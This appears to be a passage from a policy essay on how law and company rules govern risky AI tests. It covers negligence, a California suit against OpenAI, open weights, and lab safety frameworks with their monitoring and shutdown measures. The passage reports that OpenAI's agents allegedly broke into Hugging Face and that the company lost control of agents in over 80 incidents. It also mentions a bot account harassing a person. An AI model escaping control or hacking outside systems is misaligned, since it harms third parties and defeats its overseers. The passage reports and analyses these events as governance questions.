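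None of this is law, and a new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The chances of passage before then look poor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

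### If nobody gets hurt

Older and more general laws reach many people whom the AI laws miss. A person who carelessly injures someone can owe damages for negligence, whether he used a car, a chemical or a chatbot. American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Someone is negligent if he skips a precaution even though

B < P × L

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a mannequin costs $200 and a death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value that US transport officials use. Then using a live child instead of a mannequin is negligent if it carries more than about a one in 65,000 chance of killing the child. Few people could honestly have promised that a Tesla running test software in 2022 was safer than that.

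However, Cupani's son could not have won a negligence suit over it, because a negligence claim requires an injury and he had none. Two equally careless demonstrators can therefore face very different liability, depending on luck. Negligence law may still deter a demonstrator who thinks ahead, but not one who is sure nothing can go wrong.

Criminal law depends less on whether anyone gets hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that may put somebody else in danger of death or serious injury, even if no injury follows. Some laws protecting children don't require an injury either. North Carolina, where Cupani lives, makes it a crime for a parent to create, other than by accident, a substantial risk of physical injury to a child under 16. California, where Tad Park tested his car, punishes parents who willfully put a child in a situation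 that endangers the child's health.

A prosecutor would have had a stronger case against Cupani, who drove at 35 miles an hour, than against Park, who said he went far more slowly. Either father could have shown the jury a video of the car stopping. The video would be poor evidence of how risky the test was beforehand, since a dangerous test can easily end without harm, but jurors may well find it convincing.

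Negligence law is an even weaker check on open weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to rob somebody, the victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, which is hard when the criminal chose to commit the crime. Often nobody will know which model the criminal used. From December 9, 2026, EU countries have to apply a directive that treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that would cover many hobbyists.

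### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Unlike an ordinary negligence claim, a public nuisance claim can seek to remove a danger to the community before it harms more people. California counties used the same doctrine against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

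Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. He adds that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

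The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could instead count each misled customer as a separate violation, which would make the total far larger, but the order to change practices probably matters more.

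The complaint cites OpenAI's nearly decade-long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. This is fair evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it also means that a company that warns about its models is easier to sue, while one that dismisses every danger can say it didn't foresee the harm. Courts can limit this advantage by asking what a reasonable developer would have known. Otherwise, someone who sincerely doubts a danger has a better legal defense than an expert who worries about it and takes the same risk.

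### American weights and Chinese weights

No general US law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. This is better than Robert Kehoe's rule for lead, because the government would collect evidence instead of leaving that to the industry.

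Export controls could make the imbalance worse because they have traditionally not applied to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models in June, but might be useless against the same models if their weights were already public. A developer who wanted to avoid such controls would therefore have a reason to publish a model's weights.

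By late 2026, much of the argument in Washington was about who had made a model's weights. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

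Their argument about dependence is reasonable, but it has little to do with misuse. A criminal can download the weights of an American model as easily as those of a Chinese one, and building more American open models would give him more to choose from. A ban in federal contracts would not affect somebody who publishes a model to prove a point. A broader ban could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese open model to investigate the July attack.

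### What the companies have promised

Companies' own rules cover more of what happens in their laboratories than most laws do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

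OpenAI has also promised to investigate when a safeguard fails, whether or not any harm followed. This is a sensible response to the problem of harmless outcomes, because it means studying near misses. The company has promised to disclose these failures "where possible and appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree.

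OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents "safety cases" as a goal. These are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear engineering. The paper also argues that developers should already have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This would put the burden of proof on developers earlier than any law now in force does.

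But OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the July attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company in close competition may struggle to sustain that expense unless its rivals pay it too.

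Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies only to Anthropic's own releases, and the company decides when the filters are good enough.

Rules like these make it harder for a single employee to release a model just to show that the critics are wrong, because the release would have to pass a review. They have no effect on someone outside the company who has a copy of the model.

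Websites that host models and videos can sometimes stop a risky demonstration much faster than a court could. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan within days, and YouTube took down the videos of children in front of Teslas. GitHub's terms make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does, but this is little help to Scott Shambaugh while MJ Rathbun's operator stays anonymous. Hosts also make mistakes, and can remove tests that are embarrassing but harmless.

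### Who can still run the experiment

An individual who tests an agent on strangers faces few AI-specific rules in the United States. California has had a law against deceptive bots since 2019, but it covers only bots that try to sell something or influence a vote, not one that insults people to see how they react. Small developers, such as students with the budget that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had for copying GPT-2, would fall far below every threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

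Models published from abroad are harder to regulate. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, let alone from an anonymous person who uploads a file. Americans can download a model the day a foreign company publishes it. Only an international agreement would do much to solve this problem, and it would work only if governments enforced it against developers they may be proud of.

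Internal tests have almost the opposite problem, since everyone knows who runs them and few laws apply until something goes wrong. The main US law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would very likely have committed a crime. But the law is hard to apply to this case, because a program has no intent in the legal sense and OpenAI did not want the break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. But companies need to run some tests with reduced safeguards, like those in July, to find out how dangerous a model is without them.

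Requiring a license to build, test or publish anything that a developer has called dangerous would be a bad law, although it would be the simplest way to close all these gaps. A company could silence its critics by issuing a warning, and critics such as Stanislav Fort and the two students who copied GPT-2 were at least partly right. Large companies could apply for permission and wait, but a student with a good objection probably couldn't.

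A better rule would depend on whom the test endangers and would let people contradict a warning by any safe means. Computer security is a useful model. Researchers in that field long feared prosecution for finding flaws in other people's systems. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and one condition is that researchers design their work to avoid harming individuals or the public. Fort's first test and a copy of GPT-2 whose weights stayed private would meet that standard, but Kilcher's experiment would not.
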